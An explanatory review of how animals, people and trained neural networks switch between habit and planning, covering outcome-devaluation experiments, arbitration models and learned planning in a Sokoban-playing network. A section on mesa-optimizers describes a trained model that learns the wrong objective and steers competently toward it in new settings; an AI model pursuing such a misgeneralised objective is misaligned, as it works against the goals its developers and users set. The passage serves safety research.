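# When learned agents plan and when they act from habit, and how to detect the switch

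## What it means for a learned agent to plan or to act from habit

Animals, people and artificial neural networks can all learn to choose actions that bring reward. An agent acts from habit when it repeats what earned reward in the same situation before, and it plans when it works out where its options lead and takes the one whose result it now prefers. Psychologists argued over this difference in rats for much of the twentieth century. More recently, researchers have begun looking for it in trained neural networks, where they can read and alter the calculations behind each choice.

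*Investigating habits* (Smith and Graybiel, 2014) describes experiments in a T-shaped maze that show the difference between planning and habit. Rats ran up the stem, met a cue that indicated which way to turn, and found a different food in each arm. The experimenters then put the rats off one of the foods and tested them the next day with no food in the maze. Rats that had trained only until they turned correctly avoided the arm where that food had been at once. Rats that had kept practising long after that still ran to it. Both groups had made the same correct turns beforehand, so a record of those turns would not have shown which rats would keep running to that arm.

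### Habit and goal-directed control

The overtrained rats acted from habit. They repeated what past reward had reinforced in that situation, whatever the food was worth to them now. The others showed goal-directed control. In *Goals and Habits in the Brain* (2013), Dolan and Dayan call an action goal-directed if it reflects knowledge of what it leads to and the animal wants that outcome at the moment of choice. The maze experiment tests whether the animal's present wants matter, using outcome devaluation. The experimenter makes the outcome worthless after training, then checks, without feedback, whether the action continues. To test for knowledge of what the action leads to, an experimenter can make the food equally available with and without the action. A goal-directed animal then works less for it.

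Habit in this sense is narrower than in everyday speech. Speed, smoothness and a lack of hesitation usually come with practice, but as Smith and Graybiel point out, they do not reveal which strategy produces the behaviour. The length of a sequence does not reveal it either. Carr and Watson trained rats thoroughly on a complex maze and then moved the food, along with the end wall, closer to the start. The rats ran straight past the food and into the wall. A long and apparently purposeful sequence of movements can evidently be carried out as a single unit, so forty good moves in a row by a neural network do not by themselves show that it is planning.

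### Model-free and model-based computation

Habit and goal-directed control are categories of behaviour. Reinforcement learning, the theory of how a system can learn from reward and punishment to choose well, offers an account of the calculations that produce that behaviour.

A model-free learner stores a number for each situation or action, an estimate of the reward that follows from it in the long run, and favours whatever has the highest number. It learns those numbers from its own errors of prediction. In the best-known version the error is

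δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

where V(s) is the stored value of the present situation, r the reward that has just arrived, V(s′) the stored value of the next situation, and γ a factor, usually a little below one, that discounts later reward. The learner moves V(s) a small way in the direction of δ. Because V(s′) stands in for all the reward still to come, the learner need not wait for that reward before it updates. Over many runs, value spreads back from the food to the junction and from the junction to the start.

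A model-based learner stores which situations its actions lead to, and calculates values when it needs them. Starting from the current situation, it builds a tree of possible actions and resulting situations and adds up the rewards along each branch.

Suppose that the left arm holds chocolate, worth 1, and that the experimenter then spoils the chocolate. The model-free learner still has a stored value near 1 for turning left, which will fall only as it turns left and finds the spoiled chocolate. The model-based learner retrieves the facts that left leads to chocolate and that chocolate is now worth 0, so it values turning left correctly on its first run. Dolan and Dayan note that the model-based learner's demands on processing and memory soon become unrealistic as the tree deepens, while the model-free learner has almost nothing to calculate but needs a great deal of direct experience.

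The two pairs of terms differ in meaning, though much of the literature comes close to treating them as synonyms. A rat that runs on to spoiled food may well have a model of the maze that did not control that run. Its behaviour shows what governed the action, but not what else the rat could have computed.

### Planning, look-ahead and search

To pass a devaluation test, a rat needs to know only that the lever brings sugar and that it no longer wants sugar. This is a one-step model-based computation, which most people would hesitate to call a plan.

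A more demanding standard comes from Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, who studied a network that plays the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. They treat a plan as a sequence of possible future actions, and they count an agent as planning if it meets three conditions:

1. It forms plans.
2. It evaluates them by predicting their consequences.
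3. The plans influence how it acts.

Each condition excludes something that could pass for planning. A pure reflex involves no plan. A network might store a forecast of its next ten moves, as Carr and Watson's rats stored a route, but fail the evaluation condition because it has no way to weigh those moves or replace bad ones. A network might also contain a well-formed plan that has no effect on its next move. To exclude this last possibility, a researcher has to change the plan and see whether the behaviour changes with it.

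In machine learning, "planning" has usually meant consulting an explicit world model, a component that simulates the environment. Bush and colleagues accept any means of predicting consequences, which is closer to how neuroscientists use the word. They also restrict the word to what an agent does at the moment of decision. An agent that uses a simulator only during training, to improve its stored responses, does not plan in their sense when it later acts on those responses.

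Look-ahead is a weaker requirement than planning. A chess network looks ahead if it represents a position some moves away and uses that representation to choose its present move, even if it follows only one line of play and doesn't compare it with alternatives.

Search means generating several candidates and comparing them. Planning, as just described, is a search through courses of action, but the candidates could also be proofs or designs. NicholasKees and janus (2022) observe in *Searching for Search* that standard search algorithms generate candidate solutions, evaluate them and use the results to refine what they try next. People rarely search this way, which makes the boundary of the concept less clear. A chess player looks for threats, and each threat rules out every plan that fails to meet it; a traveller knows that a long trip will involve an airport before choosing the destination.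 A network that learned to search this abstractly might never represent a complete candidate solution, so a researcher who looked only for complete candidates would miss the search. The network may instead produce good answers without searching at all, using what NicholasKees and janus call a "giant bag of heuristics", a large collection of rules of thumb.

### How a network trained without a model can come to use one

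An artificial neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers, called weights, which training sets. *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (Schulz and Scheuber, 2026) defines a network's activity as the values it computes while it processes an input.

In reinforcement learning, the network receives a description of its situation and computes a probability for each available action. The program draws an action, carries it out and returns a reward. A learning rule then adjusts the weights slightly so that actions that turned out better than expected become more likely in similar situations. In Sokoban, the player pushes four boxes onto four targets and cannot pull a box back out of a corner. Bush and colleagues' network lost 0.01 points at every step, gained 1 for each box it pushed onto a target, lost 1 for each box it pushed off, and gained 10 for completing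 the puzzle. It trained for 250 million steps and received no reward for thinking ahead.

The learning rule was model-free, meaning the programmers supplied neither a simulator of the game nor a procedure for consulting one. By contrast, AlphaZero searches with the known rules of its game, and MuZero runs a hand-written search over a learned world model. But "model-free" here describes how the programmers built and trained the network, and doesn't limit what the network can learn to compute. If a small change in the weights makes the network's activity track where a pushed box will end up, the network avoids a few hopeless positions and earns more reward, so training strengthens the change. Enough such changes could add up to a model of the game and a way to use it, and Bush and colleagues found that their network does plan.

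An agent can also be trained with a model and then act without using one. In Dyna, a method Dolan and Dayan discuss, the learner trains its stored values on replayed or simulated experience, then acts on those values directly. A researcher therefore has to establish separately how an agent was trained and how it computes its next action.

### Three switches between planning and habit

Three different changes go by the name of a switch between planning and habit, and they happen on different timescales.

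The fastest switch between planning and habit happens from one decision to the next. On some runs, a rat stops at the junction and turns its head toward each arm before choosing; on others, it runs straight through. Smith and Graybiel recorded from the dorsolateral striatum, a brain region that habits depend on, and found stronger activity at the start of runs without this hesitation. The difference was present before the rat reached the junction, and it appeared even early in training, when the rats were still classed as goal-directed by the devaluation test. Arbitration is whatever determines which kind of control prevails at each choice. Once a network is trained, its weights are the same for every decision, so such a switch has to come from the input, the network's activity, or random sampling of the action.

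Over days or weeks of overtraining, goal-directed behaviour becomes habitual and hesitation at the junction becomes rarer. Rewards that arrive after varying intervals also produce habits, even without long practice. The change is reversible. In an experiment by Bouton and colleagues, which *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior* reviews, rats pressed a lever until devaluation no longer affected their pressing. A single session with an unexpected kind of food pellet made it sensitive to devaluation again. This suggests that overtraining had left the rats' knowledge of the outcome intact and had changed only what controlled their pressing. Overtraining produces habits less readily in people. Schulz and Scheuber cite five failed attempts by de Wit and colleagues to create habits this way in healthy volunteers.

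*A Unified Theory of Dual-Process Control* (2022) used a similar procedure on an artificial agent, which chose between a "lever press" that gave 1 point half the time and "leisure" that always gave 0.1. After 100 to 2,000 trials, the lever stopped giving points and leisure rose to an average of 0.6. The paper measured how often the agent still pressed the lever after 750 more trials with the new rewards. Because the agent kept learning during those trials, persistent pressing could reflect slow relearning as well as habit. A test without feedback avoids this ambiguity.

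The remaining switch is the onset of planning while a network trains. A new network has random weights and cannot plan, but it may become able to later. Bush and colleagues followed this change through checkpoints, copies of the network saved every million steps. Onset runs in the opposite direction to overtraining, in which a rat that could already weigh outcomes stops doing so. At onset the network also gains a new ability, whereas arbitration and overtraining determine whether an agent uses an ability it already has.

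The same behavior can therefore have different causes at different stages of training. If a network keeps heading for a worthless target, an early checkpoint may lack the ability to plan, while a late one may have that ability but not use it. Findings about what makes a rat stop and deliberate are relevant to how a trained network selects between planning and habit, but they are a much weaker guide to when training will produce a network that can plan.

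### Mesa-optimizers

The onset of planning is the switch that matters most for AI safety. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective represented inside the system. Training is also a search of this kind, through possible weights. A trained model that is itself an optimizer is called a mesa-optimizer.

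The definition concerns internal structure. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle very reliably, but it was the cap's designer who searched for a way to do that. Similarly, a network can score well on an objective without representing that objective or searching for ways to achieve it.

Hubinger and colleagues had two worries about models that search. Programmers might unintentionally build a powerful optimizer that takes extreme actions in pursuit of its objective. The objective might also be wrong, because programmers don't specify it directly and training selects whatever objective produces good results in the training situations. The researchers imagine an agent that is rewarded for reaching doors in mazes where every door is red. The agent could learn to seek either doors or red things, and its training score would be the same. In a new maze with blue doors and some other red objects,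 an agent that seeks red things would steer efficiently to the wrong place. Search makes this worse than an ordinary malfunction because an agent that works out its route afresh can stay competent in a maze it has never seen, whereas a fixed set of turns learned in the old mazes would probably fail.

Learned planning may not amount to mesa-optimization, because a network could compare plans without representing a general objective. Hubinger and colleagues were ultimately worried about systems that consistently push toward an unsafe objective, and they acknowledged that it was unclear whether internal search is necessary or sufficient for that.

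## The devaluation test in animals and people

Whether a system searches for good outcomes depends on its internal workings, but psychologists who studied habits in rats had mainly behavioural evidence. Outcome devaluation became their standard test for distinguishing habit from goal-directed control. Each step of the procedure rules out a particular alternative explanation, and much of the dispute about habits in people is about whether some of these steps worked as intended.

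### The rat experiment, step by step

Adams and Dickinson (1981) trained hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of food, and gave them another kind whether or not they pressed. They then gave one group an aversion to the lever food and a control group an aversion to the other food. When the rats were later tested with the lever but no food, the first group pressed less than the controls.

The rat has to develop the aversion away from the lever, because if it pressed, ate and then felt ill, even a model-free learner would come to press less. Hu, Fujimaki and colleagues (2025) used a typical modern procedure in *Effect of the reinforcement rate on goal-directed and habitual choices*. On one day of a two-day cycle, a rat ate one food and then received an injection of lithium chloride, which causes nausea. On the other day, it ate a different food and received harmless salt water. The rats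 went through five such cycles with no lever to press, so only a rat that connected the lever with the first food, and that food with nausea, had reason to press less afterwards.

The test takes place without food because a few pellets of the devalued food would teach any learner to press less.

Any rat presses less when pressing goes unrewarded, and nausea might make an animal sluggish or wary of the experimenters. Comparison with a still-valued outcome controls for both effects. Adams and Dickinson's control rats had also become averse to a food, but not the one the lever had produced, so a difference in pressing had to come from the link between the lever and its food.

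A rat may keep pressing because it still likes the food, so researchers check by offering the food freely (a consumption test) or letting the rat press for it again (a reacquisition test). Adams and Dickinson used a reacquisition test to show that the aversions in their two groups were about equally strong.

### More training, in mice and rats

Adams then varied the amount of training, and reported in 1982 that rats with much more practice kept pressing for the devalued food. Manusky, Green and colleagues (2026) reported a similar result in *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*. They held the animals' heads still so that researchers could later follow individual brain cells while a habit forms. Twenty-seven mice pressed a lever for a chocolate or vanilla drink, which became available at intervals averaging 30 seconds. After the same preliminary training, some mice had a one-hour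 session on this schedule each day for two days, and others for seven.

Manusky and colleagues devalued the drink by letting each mouse have as much as it wanted for 45 minutes before a ten-minute test without rewards. On one test day the mouse filled up on the flavour it had been earning, and on another day on the other flavour, which controlled for simply being full. They scored each mouse as

devaluation index = D / (D + V)

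where D is the number of presses on the devalued day and V the number on the valued day. A mouse that ignores the change in value scores 0.5, and one that stops pressing for the devalued drink altogether scores 0. Mice with two sessions pressed much less on the devalued day. Mice with seven sessions pressed about equally on both days.

The same mice took an omission test, in which a drink arrived every 20 seconds unless the mouse pressed, which restarted the clock. The overtrained mice kept pressing and so earned fewer drinks than the others. They still pressed more than the others in a test the next day.

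In an experiment with 39 mice, Manusky and colleagues also silenced the dorsolateral striatum, the region that habits depend on, during the tests. Overtrained mice then adjusted to both devaluation and omission, much as briefly trained mice did. Since the same training and free drinking led to a normal drop in pressing once that region was silenced, it is hard to attribute the overtrained mice's persistence to a failed devaluation or to ignorance of what the lever produced.

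Long training does not always produce a habit, even in rodents. Hu and colleagues gave rats 15 sessions with two levers, presented one at a time, each with its own food. Rats that could earn food every 15 seconds on average became insensitive to devaluation, while rats that had to wait 90 seconds did not. The faster schedule had also delivered more rewards, about 1,400 against 470, so another experiment gave the smaller total to the rats on the faster schedule and the larger total to those on the slower one. Both groups then remained goal-directed. In these experiments, a high rate of reward produced a habit only when the rats also earned a large number of rewards. Earlier studies that Hu and colleagues review found that rats free to choose between two levers with different foods can stay goal-directed even after extensive training.

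### Overtraining in people

For years the evidence that overtraining creates habits in people rested on a single experiment, published by Tricomi and colleagues in 2009. The 31 participants pressed keys to earn two snacks, for either one day or three, and then ate one snack until they no longer wanted it. The three-day group kept pressing for that snack. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) reported five experiments that looked for the same effect, the last two of which were attempts to repeat Tricomi's.

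| Participants | Task | Training compared | How the outcome lost its value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 74 | Press a pedal to avoid a shock to one wrist | 2 or 33 trials per signal | Experimenters disconnected the electrodes on one wrist |
| 72 | Press a pedal to avoid a loud noise in one ear | 4, 48 or 96 trials per signal | Experimenters removed one earpiece |
| 43 | Press keys to win coins with different symbols | 32 and 160 trials per picture, in the same people | Participants learned that some coins now cost them points |
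| 64 | Press keys for M&Ms or corn chips | One or three days (about 1,900 or 8,600 presses) | Participants ate their fill of one snack |
| 51 | Press keys for M&Ms or popcorn | One or three days (about 2,100 or 11,400 presses) | Participants ate their fill of one snack |

In all five experiments, people responded less for the devalued outcome, and longer training did not reliably weaken this reduction in any of them. In the shock experiment, pedal-pressing fell by 74 percentage points for the disconnected wrist and by 2 for the other. The noise experiment showed a hint of a training effect, but the people with the most practice did no worse than those with the least. In each of the last three experiments, the results favoured a model without a training effect over one with it by a factor of about four.

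This evidence is moderate and covers at most three days of practice. De Wit and colleagues cite a diary study in which people took 66 days on average to form a new everyday habit. They also suggest that their participants may have formed habits and overridden them. In an earlier experiment with the avoidance task, patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder kept responding to the devalued threat more than healthy people did, but only after extended training. Both groups may have acquired the habit, with only the healthy participants able to suppress it.

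Two other teams, led by Pool and by Gera, also failed to repeat Tricomi's result, but they interpreted the failure differently. They sorted participants by how much their pressing changed after devaluation, and found that it hardly changed for most people in both training groups. They took this to mean that the task creates habits within a day, so extra practice has no further effect.

Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, suspected instead that many of these people still wanted the snack. Participants who are full may be collecting food for later, since they know nobody will force them to eat what they earn. Others may stop eating early because they fear looking greedy. In both cases, their continued pressing would be goal-directed.

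To make the loss of value harder to miss, Vázquez-Millán and colleagues replaced the snacks with on-screen diamonds and gold bars worth real money. After one or three days of training, the 107 students read that one of the two would now reduce their earnings. The length of training again made no significant difference to how far pressing fell. But this time 71 of the 107 were in the group that clearly adjusted, and the share was higher after three days (40 of 52) than after one (31 of 55), whereas a growing habit would have lowered it.

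People whose pleasantness ratings suggested that devaluation had worked less well also changed their pressing less. The rank correlation was 0.32, and a reanalysis of the Pool and Gera data gave 0.20 and 0.28. These correlations are modest, so weak devaluation probably explains only part of the persistence. The experiment also had no comparison group that ate snacks, and announcing a monetary loss may itself encourage deliberate choice. But the reanalysis weakens the claim that most people form a habit in a day. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues found another flaw in the sorting method, which relies on changes in pressing. Some of their participants had pressed so little during training that they counted as insensitive even though they never pressed for the devalued item in the test.

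Newer tasks have had more success. *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* describes a phone game in which longer training reduced sensitivity to devaluation, but the most engaged players, who got more practice and more rewards, were more likely to stay goal-directed. *Naturally disengaging control to reveal habits* reports inflexible responding within a session of about an hour, although the researchers had to exclude roughly half the participants in one experiment and 30% in another. Overtraining can apparently produce habit-like behaviour in people, but the result depends heavily on the task.

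### Limiting the time to prepare

If people form habits and then override them, the habits should show when there is no time to override them. Hardwick and colleagues tested this in 2019 with a forced-response method. Participants learned and practised a response to each of several signals, then learned that some signals now required a different response. In the test they heard four evenly spaced tones and had to respond on the last one. The signal appeared at an unpredictable moment before that tone, so the experimenters controlled how long each person had to prepare. With little time, people often gave the old response, and did so more after long training. This effect of training disappeared when they had more time.

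Several teams have reproduced the effect of preparation time, but their method, called remapping, changes which response is correct, not the value of the outcome. Rafei, Suddell and colleagues (2026), in *Does time pressure reveal habits?*, therefore applied the same time limits to a devaluation test. Participants played a character called Sam, who contacted four organisations by phone or by bicycle and was rewarded with points and a picture of either people or nature. They completed 1,440 training trials over six sessions. Then 29 people learned that Sam was bored with one kind of picture and had to withhold the responses that led to it. Another 28 learned that two organisations had switched their preferred method of contact. Both groups had between 0.2 and 1.4 seconds to prepare each response.

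Rafei and colleagues measured habit in the devaluation test as

H = 1 − [P(press | valued) − P(press | devalued)]

where each P is the proportion of trials on which the person pressed. Someone who always presses for the valued outcome and never for the other scores 0; someone who makes no distinction scores 1. For remapping they used the proportion of correct responses to unchanged signals, minus the proportion of old responses to changed ones. With more time to prepare, the remapping score fell from about 0.50 to 0.10. The devaluation score fell only from about 0.38 to 0.32.

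The two tests differed even more in their raw responses. With more preparation time, old responses in the remapping test became rarer, while presses for the devalued picture became slightly more common, although two participants who did the reverse of their instructions accounted for much of that rise. One likely reason for the difference is that a hurried person in the devaluation test can do nothing, which is the correct response to a devalued outcome. With the least preparation time, people withheld about a fifth of their responses even when the outcome was still valuable. Participants' knowledge of which organisation went with which picture also fell, from 93% correct at the start to 79% after training, and those who knew less tended to discriminate less between valued and devalued outcomes.

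The comparison could not isolate the effect of practice, because Rafei and colleagues recruited the two groups separately and had no group with minimal training. But they also cite Martínez-López and colleagues, who gave the same people a remapping test and a test of how much devaluation slowed their correct responses. The two habit scores did not correlate. Remapping seems to measure how strongly a practised response intrudes when a person must select a new one. A devaluation test depends much more on remembering outcomes and withholding a response, so a person could plausibly do well on one test and badly on the other.

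### A planner that fails the test

A rat might know what the lever produces, have an aversion to that food, plan every press, and still fail the devaluation test. Garrett, Allan and Daw (2023), in *Model based control can give rise to devaluation insensitive choice*, demonstrated this with a simulated agent that had no model-free component.

The agent assumes that the world may work differently in different contexts, and that it cannot observe directly which context it is in. It infers the context from clues such as the surroundings, whether a lever is present and what happens after each action. By Bayes' rule,

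P(context | clues) ∝ P(clues | context) × P(context)

so a context becomes more probable if it predicts the clues well and was probable to begin with. The agent keeps a separate record for each context of what each action leads to, and it can add a new context when none of the old ones fits. It then plans with the records for the contexts it considers likely.

During training, the agent learns that pressing the lever produces a pellet and that eating the pellet is pleasant, with a value of 1. During devaluation, eating a pellet leads to illness, with a value of −3. If the agent attributes both experiences to one context, the illness replaces the pleasure in its record and it stops pressing. If it attributes the illness to a new context, its record of the training context does not change. If it then returns to the lever 95% sure that it is in the training context, it expects eating a pellet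 to be worth 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × (−3) = 0.80, so pressing is sensible.

More training makes the agent more likely to separate the contexts, because illness after 60 pleasant pellets is more surprising than illness after 30. In Garrett and colleagues' simulations, agents with 30 training trials pressed far less after devaluation than control agents that had received food and illness separately. With 60 trials, the difference was no longer significant. The simulated agents therefore showed the usual pattern of overtraining even though they cannot form habits.

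The agents also passed the consumption test, refusing the freely available pellet after both short and long training. The test has no lever, so it resembled the devaluation phase, and the agents drew on what they had learned there. Researchers had taken the combination of refusing the food and continuing to press the lever as evidence against planning, but these planning agents did both.

Some evidence from real rats fits this account. Bouton and colleagues found that an aversion formed in different surroundings did not reduce pressing, although the rats still ate less of the food in the place where they had learned to press. The simulated agents did the same. Hu and colleagues' procedure partly guards against this problem because four of their five devaluation cycles took place in the chamber where the rats had learned to press.

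The simulations show that a planner could behave this way, but not that overtrained animals are planning. Garrett and colleagues think brains probably use model-free shortcuts too, and they acknowledge that their account works less well when fullness devalues the food, because being full during the test gives the animal a clue to the relevant context. They also expect an agent to press less if it infers a new context after pressing stops producing rewards. Both points make the account a poor fit for Manusky and colleagues' overtrained mice, which kept pressing for the drink when they were full of it and later pressed even when pressing delayed the reward.

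### What a pass and a failure license

If an agent passes the devaluation test with the controls in place, the outcome's current value affected its action. The agent must have stored some connection between the action and the outcome, unless it had already learned the right response by acting while the outcome was worthless. Passing requires only one step of prediction, so it is not evidence of a longer plan. It also does not show that the agent has no habit, because a person who passes with ample time may still produce the practised response when hurried.

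It is also uncertain whether passing the devaluation test predicts other measures of model-based control. *Model-based learning protects against forming habits* reports that people who relied more on model-based learning in the two-step task, a choice task designed to separate it from model-free learning, were also more sensitive to devaluation. The phone-game study found no such link, and in an exploratory analysis, model-free learning was associated with goal-directed behaviour.

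Failing the test shows that the change in value did not control the action, which can have several causes besides habit. The individual may still want the outcome, may have forgotten which action produces it, or may believe the devaluation applies somewhere else. A consumption test checks only the first of these possibilities, and a group average can hide the people for whom devaluation never worked.

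Even when researchers have excluded those causes, failing the test does not show whether the habit is strong or goal-directed control is weak, as de Wit and colleagues point out. Manusky and colleagues could distinguish the two in their mice only by intervening in the brain. When they silenced the dorsolateral striatum, the overtrained mice took the value of the drink into account again, so they had not lost that ability.

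## Theories of when a brain plans: uncertainty, time and effort

Manusky and colleagues' overtrained mice could still act on the value of the drink, but something had stopped that ability from controlling their pressing. Theories of arbitration try to explain what stopped it. Most start from the observation that planning takes time or effort, or can lead to errors. They disagree about which of these matters most, and about how a brain could tell whether planning is worthwhile before doing it.

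### Control by the more certain system

Daw, Niv and Dayan (2005), in *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control*, proposed that the brain estimates the value of each action in two ways, one model-based and one model-free, and acts on the estimate it is more certain of. Both systems estimate the same quantity, Q(s, a), the probability that action a in situation s will eventually bring reward if the animal chooses as well as possible afterwards:

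Q(s, a) = R(s), if s ends the trial

Q(s, a) = Σ T(s, a, s′) × max Q(s′, a′), otherwise

R(s) is the probability of reward in a final situation s, and T(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a leads from s to s′. The sum is over every situation that could come next, and the maximum is over the actions available in that next situation. The model-based system learns T and R and computes Q from the equation when it has to choose, while the model-free system looks up a stored Q.

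Each system also tracks how uncertain its estimates are, as a variance. The rule for arbitration is then:

use Q_MB if Var(Q_MB) < Var(Q_MF); otherwise use Q_MF

Uncertainty here means ignorance, not chance. A system that knows a lever pays off exactly half the time is certain of the lever's value.

The model-based system has the advantage early in training because a single experience can change its estimates throughout the task. Once a rat has found food in the magazine, the tray where pellets arrive, every action that leads there gains value the next time the system calculates. The model-free system has to pass value back one situation at a time. With long training the advantage can reverse. A brain that searches many possible futures has to skip some and will make mistakes, which Daw and colleagues represent as noise that accumulates with each step of the search. Looking up a stored value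 adds almost no noise. Neither system becomes fully certain, because the world may change and make old observations less relevant, but the stored value can end up more certain than the calculated one.

This account predicts which actions become habits. In simulations with one lever and one food, the lever press became habitual, while entering the food magazine stayed goal-directed because it takes one less step of search. Rats show the same pattern, but the evidence on magazine entry is thin. In the main experiment that Daw and colleagues cite, the effect was significant only across several pooled groups of animals, some with brain lesions. When the simulated agent could press a lever for one reward or pull a chain for another, it stayed goal-directed even after long training, because it spread its experience over more actions.

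A weakness of the model is that both systems finish their calculations before the comparison, so an agent built this way would save no time by acting from habit.

### The price of time

Rats at a junction seem to spend time planning. Dolan and Dayan note that rats that look back and forth more at choice points are better learners, and that damage to the hippocampus, a region that represents the animal's surroundings, eliminates this looking. The looking also fades with practice, which a model with two always active systems does not explain.

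In *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes*, Keramati, Dezfouli and Piray (2011) treat time as the main drawback of planning. In their model, the habit system is fast and stores a mean and a variance for the value of each action. The goal-directed system is slow, but they assume that it finds the true value. Before running it, the agent estimates how much knowing an action's true value would help.

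Information helps only if it changes the choice. Let Q₁ and Q₂ be the stored values of the best and second-best actions, and q the true value of the action in question:

gain = Q₂ − q, if the action looks best but q is below Q₂

gain = q − Q₁, if the action does not look best but q is above Q₁

gain = 0, otherwise

The agent does not know q, so it averages the gain over the habit system's distribution of possible values. The result is the value of perfect information, or VPI. The cost of finding q is the reward the agent could have earned in the meantime, which is the deliberation time τ multiplied by the average reward rate R̄. The agent deliberates about an action if

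VPI > R̄ × τ

Suppose that the stored values of two actions are 1.0 and 0.8, that deliberation takes 0.5 seconds, and that reward has been arriving at an average of 0.05 per second. Deliberation then costs 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.025. If the possible values of the better action follow a normal distribution with standard deviation s, and d is the gap of 0.2 between the two stored values, averaging the gain gives

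VPI = s × φ(d/s) − d × Φ(−d/s)

where φ is the height of the standard normal curve at a point and Φ is the area under the curve to the left of it. Training shrinks s:

| Standard deviation s | φ(d/s) | Φ(−d/s) | VPI | Compared with the cost of 0.025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.300 | 0.319 | 0.252 | 0.045 | Worth more, so the agent deliberates |
| 0.232 | 0.275 | 0.194 | 0.025 | Break-even |
| 0.100 | 0.054 | 0.023 | 0.0008 | Worth less, so the agent acts from habit |

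In the last row, deliberation would have to take less than about 0.02 seconds to be worthwhile. But if both actions had a stored value of 1.0, the gap d would be zero, and the same small uncertainty of 0.1 would make information worth 0.040. The agent would then keep deliberating even after long training, because a small error could lead it to choose the wrong action.

Keramati and colleagues simulated the devaluation procedure with 40 or 240 training trials. After 40 trials, the agents were still deliberating and changed their behaviour at once when the food lost its value. In the longer training, the agents had stopped deliberating by about trial 100, so at first they went on pressing after the food was devalued. No food arrived during the test, so the average reward rate fell and the agents gave up less reward by taking time to deliberate. The stored values of the two available actions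 also moved closer together. The agents eventually resumed deliberating, and their pressing changed.

The model also fits some findings on response times. When the correct responses in a task suddenly swap, people take longer to start a response while they learn the new rule, but the movement itself takes no longer. People also respond more slowly when they have more options, until practice removes the difference. However, response time in the model grows in proportion to the number of options, while people's response times grow more slowly than that.

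Keramati and colleagues compared what their model and the model of Daw and colleagues predict after extensive training:

| What the animal can do | If the more certain system controls | If deliberation has to repay its time |
|---|---|---|
| One action for one outcome | Habit | Habit |
| Two actions for the same outcome | Habit or goal-directed, depending on the model's settings | Goal-directed |
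| Two actions for different outcomes of equal value | Goal-directed | Goal-directed |
| Two actions for different outcomes of clearly unequal value | Goal-directed | Habit |

By 2011, nobody had tested the two cases where the models differ. Both cases require the two actions to be available at the same time.

Hu and colleagues later found that rats formed habits only when rewards were both frequent and numerous. This fits the rule well, although they were not testing it. Under the rule, an animal misses more reward while deliberating when rewards are frequent, and further information is less useful to it after many rewards. Each makes a habit more likely, and the two together make it most likely. Other theories also connect habits to reward schedules, so this is only modest support.

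The assumption of perfect information is a problem when an agent is new to a task. Its habit system is very uncertain, so the rule makes it deliberate, but its model of the task may be just as poor. Keramati and colleagues accept that the rule wastes time in such cases, but argue that this is short-lived because a model-based system learns quickly and can often use what it sees or is told.

### Reliability estimated from recent errors

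An agent could avoid this waste by checking how well its model has been predicting. Lee, Shimojo and O'Doherty (2014), in *Neural Computations Underlying Arbitration between Model-Based and Model-free Learning*, proposed that the brain judges both systems by their recent errors. *Effects of subclinical depression on prefrontal–striatal model-based and model-free learning*, which uses a version of their model, defines the two kinds of error as follows:

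reward prediction error = r + Q_MF(s′, a′) − Q_MF(s, a)

state prediction error = 1 − T(s, a, s′)

The reward prediction error drives model-free learning. The state prediction error measures how unexpected the new situation was, given the model-based system's predictions. If that system assigned a probability of 0.9 to a door leading to the kitchen and 0.1 to it leading to another room, finding the kitchen produces an error of 0.1 and finding the other room produces an error of 0.9.

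The model turns each history of errors into an estimate of uncertainty, χ, and the two estimates push control in opposite directions. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Neurocomputational model of compulsivity*, give the equations:

α = A_α / (1 + exp[B_α(1 − χ_MF)])

β = A_β / (1 + exp[B_β(1 − χ_MB)])

dP/dt = α(1 − P) − βP

P is the weight on model-based control. The rate α moves control toward the model-based system and rises with the uncertainty of the model-free one, while β does the reverse. The constants A and B, which researchers fit to each person's choices, set how large and how steep these effects are. If the rates stay the same, P settles at α/(α + β), so rates of 0.3 and 0.1 would give the model-based system three quarters of the weight. The agent then acts on a blend of the two values:

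Q = P × Q_MB + (1 − P) × Q_MF

Kim, Lee and colleagues used the model to compare 30 patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder and 30 healthy people. The patients relied more on model-free control. In the model, this resulted from greater uncertainty in their model-based system, which suggests weak goal-directed control rather than a strong habit. The researchers inferred the uncertainty from choices, so this interpretation depends on the model being right.

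Brains may weigh systems by their reliability in general, even when neither system plans. In *Contribution of amygdala to dynamic model arbitration under uncertainty*, Woo, Costa and colleagues (2025) studied monkeys that had to work out whether reward depended on which picture they chose or on which side it appeared. The model that best explained healthy monkeys' choices kept adjusting the weight on each possibility according to its reliability.

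### Whether planning pays

None of these models treats mental effort as a cost to set against what planning earns in a particular task. Kool, Gershman and Cushman (2017), in *Cost-Benefit Arbitration Between Multiple Reinforcement-Learning Systems*, proposed that people make this comparison. Written as an inequality, their idea is that a person plans when

m × (R_MB − R_MF) > c

where R_MB and R_MF are the average rewards that each kind of control earns in this task, m is a multiplier for the stakes, and c is the effort cost of planning.

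Testing this idea requires a task in which planning earns more reward. The standard two-step task, which separates model-based from model-free learners by how they respond to rare transitions, does not meet that requirement. In *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?*, Kool, Cushman and Gershman (2016) simulated agents that ranged from purely model-free to purely model-based and found that they all earned about the same. Even a perfect understanding of the task's structure helps very little, because the first choice leads to the intended place only 70% of the time, and a win or loss there is weak evidence about a chance of reward that keeps drifting.

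Their revised task had two starting points and gave rewards in points, and each choice always led to the same place. A planner could use what it had learned from one starting point when it began at the other. In simulations, planning now earned more points. People who planned more also earned more, with a correlation of 0.55 across 184 participants. On the original task, the correlation was 0.10 across 197 participants, which was not significant. People also planned more on the revised task without being told to. That increase alone was weak evidence that people weigh the benefits of planning against the effort it takes, because the revised task included losses, which might have made them more careful.

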